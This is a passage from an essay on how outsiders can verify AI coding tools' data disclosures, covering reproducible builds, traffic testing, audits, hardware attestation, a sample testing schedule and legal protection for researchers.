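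*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch et al., 2022) tested these labels by planting 18 pieces of recognisable data on test phones, opening 1,687 apps from the German App Store and recording the traffic. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their label didn't mention. The true share was probably higher, because the team never logged in or tapped anything after opening each app.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22% claimed in their privacy labels to collect no data, and 68.6% of those contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran. Some of those labels may still have been accurate, because Apple lets developers leave out data that they don't keep after answering a request. In 2023 Mozilla compared the Google Play labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%.

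Many of these errors were probably honest. Developers build apps from other companies' code libraries and often don't know what data those libraries send. Apple responded by requiring the makers of many common libraries to supply their own data declarations from May 2024, and its software can now combine these into a report for the developer. This helps developers who didn't know about the collection but does little to stop those who lie. It's unclear how much more accurate the labels have become.

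Apple would struggle to record the traffic of nearly two million apps after every update. Far fewer coding agents are widely used, so outsiders could realistically check every release. They have five main methods, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Publishing the client's code

xAI and Z.ai both published their client's code after outsiders exposed the uploads. This lets anyone look for upload code in the current version, but it reveals very little about the version that caused the problem.

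xAI released Grok Build's code on 15 July 2026 as a single commit, so Willison couldn't see how the program had developed. According to Amplifying's *Grok Build*, a profile of the tool, xAI pushes updates to the public copy from its internal code and doesn't accept outside contributions. Outsiders can therefore read the result but not the discussion behind a change.

Z.ai promised on 18 September to publish ZCode's code and did so three days later, but only in a narrow sense. Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reports that ferstar found only two commits in the public copy and no development history. As 林 and 郑 argue, a release that contains only the repaired version proves nothing about past behaviour. A saved copy of an old installer is the best evidence of how the product used to behave.

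A complete history would have helped users learn when the uploads began and which files each version collected. Companies sometimes have good reasons to remove history, because it can contain old passwords or customers' names. They could still publish the source of each affected version without the history in between.

Large codebases are also hard to check. Willison counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build. At 500 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read them all. In practice, inspectors search for the relevant parts, often with AI's help, as Willison did, and can miss some of them.

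### Reproducible builds

Users normally install a finished program rather than build it from the published code, so a company could publish clean code and ship something else. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same program, down to the last bit.

For a coding tool, the check would work like this:

1. The maker publishes the source for one release, with the exact versions of the tools used to build it.
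2. An outsider builds the program on a separate machine.
3. The outsider removes the maker's digital signature from the official program, because only the maker can create it.
4. The outsider calculates a hash of both programs. If the hashes match, the official program came from the published source.

Two builds from the same source code can differ even when the maker is honest, because many build tools insert the current time or a folder name. The maker can fix this, and the method is practical enough that Tor Browser and Signal's Android app both support reproducible builds.

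cereblab recorded the hash of Grok Build 0.2.93, the version that uploaded repositories. Other people can use it to confirm that they have the same file, but they can't rebuild that file, because xAI published its code only afterwards. Users who compile the current version themselves don't need to trust xAI's installer. They can even connect it to a model on their own machine, although most subscribers presumably want xAI's model.

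The maker should also add the hash of every release to a public list from which nobody can delete entries. Otherwise the maker could send an altered version to a few customers, and everyone else's checks would still succeed.

A reproducible build shows that an installed program matches its source, but it doesn't make the program behave well. Grok Build could have passed this check with its upload code visible in the source. The check also doesn't cover remote flags.

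### Comparing traffic with the declaration

An automated test can install each new release on a clean machine, run a fixed set of tasks, record the traffic and compare it with the declaration.

This works to some extent even if the tester can't decrypt the data. ZCode encrypted its packages, but ferstar could see that the program kept connections open to Z.ai's server and to two Alibaba Cloud storage servers. If the declaration had omitted those storage servers, ZCode would have failed the test without anyone decrypting a package. Grok Build sent data to Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, so an accurate declaration would have needed a row for Mixpanel.

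The main weakness of testing is that a maker could treat test accounts differently. ZCode asked the server for permission before each upload, so the server could refuse uploads from any account it recognised as a tester's. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests. Testers should therefore buy ordinary subscriptions under names that the maker doesn't know.

Even without any cheating, a company may turn on a practice for only some accounts. If it affects 1% of them at random, ten test accounts will all miss it about 90% of the time:

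0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A tester would need 299 accounts for a 95% chance of catching it. Few testers could afford that many, but thousands of users could use free software to compare their own logs of outgoing data with the declaration. This is a good reason to require logs that users can export.

Traffic tests can't show what happens to data after a company receives it. For example, Z.ai plans to let customers of its model platform apply for an arrangement under which it doesn't retain their content, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). The planned policy has exceptions for files, batches of requests, and anything Z.ai keeps for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. The recorded traffic would look the same whether or not Z.ai followed the policy.

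### Audits and their shelf life

An auditor can inspect the server side if the company allows it, including the stored data, the records of who opened it, and the settings behind remote flags.

The ZCode audits show how timing can limit what auditors find. Z.ai's announcement, carried by the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives both auditors' findings. NSFOCUS inspected the storage and also reviewed the client, where it found no way for version 3.14.0 to trigger a snapshot or send out files. But Z.ai had invited the auditors after it finished its repairs, when there were no packages left to count.

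Users wanted their code deleted quickly, and waiting for an auditor would have kept it on Z.ai's servers longer. A company can largely avoid this conflict by saving an inventory before deleting anything. The inventory would list each package's size, date, account and hash, and every time someone opened it. An auditor could then establish what the company had held, and users could find out whether they were affected.

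Z.ai promised a full assessment report. It also said it would publish a code security audit every month, according to 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议*. The promise of monthly audits is much easier to check than the promise of deletion, because anyone can look for the October and November audits.

Monthly reports would be useful because ZCode changes quickly. Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists 52 updates, the latest being version 4.1.2 on 1 December. If those cover the whole period since ZCode's launch in July, Z.ai averaged two or three updates a week. Version 4.1.2 added browser control, which could expose kinds of data that the auditors of version 3.14.0 had no reason to consider.

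林 and 郑 compare such audits with those of public companies' accounts. They think the form is right but see two gaps. The law requires companies to keep accounts, but nothing requires the maker of a coding agent to record what left a user's computer. Financial auditors can also be liable for bad work, while auditors of coding agents face no comparable liability. They add that an annual report on a tool that changes weekly is already out of date when it is published.

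That objection applies most to an audit of a single version. An auditor can also examine how the company makes changes: who can turn on an upload remotely, whether a second person has to approve it, and whether a failed traffic test blocks a release. Those findings should stay valid longer, because a company changes its procedures less often than its code. One type of SOC 2 report, which many software companies commission from accountants, tests whether controls worked over a period of months. The auditors hired under the White House Accord could do the same for coding tools.

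### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation lets a user's computer check which software a server is running before sending it any data. A processor in the server calculates a hash of the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The user's computer connects only if the signed hash is on a published list.

Apple has used this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it, and the phone sends requests only to servers that prove they are running a listed version. Meta and Google announced comparable systems in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp and Google's own products. Some smaller companies sell access to open models this way.

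Attestation could help outsiders check things that are otherwise very hard for them to verify. If the published software had no code for storing requests, users would have good evidence that the server didn't store them. The hash could also cover the model's weights, so users could tell whether the model had changed without seeing the weights.

Attestation would be difficult to introduce for the leading coding tools. Their makers would have to publish server software that is now secret, or at least show it to an auditor, because a hash is of little use if nobody has read the code it identifies. They also update this software often, and Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, each of which would need its own form of attestation. Detecting misuse complicates this further, since someone may need to read flagged requests.

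The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is less of a concern for users worried about remote hackers than for users who distrust the company that owns the building.

### A schedule for one tool

The table applies these methods to Larkspur, the imaginary coding agent whose declaration appeared earlier.

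| When | What to run | Who runs it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release | Rebuild the client and compare hashes | Independent tester | A difference that the maker can't explain |
| Each release | An ordinary task and an idle session, with each data setting on and off | The maker before release, then the independent tester | An unlisted server, a broken limit, a switch that doesn't work, or a canary from an unopened or blocked file |
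| Each month | The same traffic tests on an unchanged version, from ten ordinary accounts in several countries | Independent tester | Any of the above, or a change missing from the changelog |
| Each month | Fixed questions that compare the model with saved answers | Independent tester | A clear change in the answers that the maker hasn't announced and can't explain |
| Each year | Storage, deletion, training data, abuse detection and control of remote flags | Auditor with server access | Data kept too long or used for an undeclared purpose, or a flag that one person can change alone |

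The monthly traffic test exists because of remote flags. Larkspur fetches its flags every hour, so a practice could still start and stop between two tests. A machine that stays on and saves every set of flags would make such a practice much harder to miss, at little cost.

Large customers could split the cost of the independent tester, because a tester who depends on the maker for income has a reason to be lenient, and one who works for a competitor has a reason to be harsh.

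If a test can't run, the tester should record "not checked" instead of a pass. The tester should repeat any failure on a second machine and then give the maker three days to reply. The 90 days that security researchers often allow for repairs would be too long here, because users who know about an unexpected upload can protect themselves by closing the tool.

A published failure could look like this:

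> **Larkspur 4.3 failed on 12 January 2027.** With "Allow wiki uploads" off, the client sent 38 MB to wiki.larkspur.example during an idle session. The upload contained a canary from a file the agent hadn't opened. Two testers got this result on separate machines. The recordings don't show whether the company stored the data. The company blames a faulty remote flag, which it turned off on 14 January. The client passed a retest on 15 January.

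The notice should link to the recordings, rate how serious the failure was, and stay online after the repair. If the tester turns out to be wrong, the correction should appear in the same place.

### Protecting the people who check

Outsiders found most of the undisclosed practices of 2026 without the makers' permission. Makers' terms of service often forbid some of the methods these outsiders used. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have both prohibited reverse engineering. A company that objects to an inspection can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

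The EU's Software Directive gives lawful users the right to observe, study and test how a program works while they use it, and a contract can't take this right away. It should cover much of a traffic test. The right to convert a program back into readable code is narrower and exists mostly so that other software can work with the program.

Legal protection in the United States depends more on the purpose of the research. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not bringing computer hacking charges over good-faith security research, and copyright law exempts similar work. Both define such research as looking for security flaws. An upload that the company built in deliberately may not count as a flaw, so a researcher who checks a disclosure has less certain protection than one who looks for bugs. Neither the policy nor the exemption stops a company from suing for breach of contract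 or closing the researcher's account.

Publishing the client's code solves part of the problem. xAI and Z.ai both released theirs under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to study and modify it. But the licence doesn't cover the companies' servers or the older versions they never published.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research. A disclosure standard could include a similar promise:

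> Anyone may inspect the client, record and decrypt its traffic on their own machine, and publish what they find. The maker will not sue them, report them or close their account for doing so. They must use their own accounts and data, and must not disrupt the service. This promise overrides any other term.

The main objection is that resellers and distillers could claim to be researchers. The promise wouldn't help them much, because it doesn't cover selling access or collecting a model's answers for training. Someone outside the company should settle disputes over closed accounts, since the company has an interest in the result.

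Rewards can also help. Z.ai said it would pay people who report problems, depending on how serious the problems are. Bug bounties often require researchers to stay silent until the company agrees to publication. The standard should forbid that condition in rewards for reporting undisclosed practices, because it would let a maker pay to keep its users uninformed.
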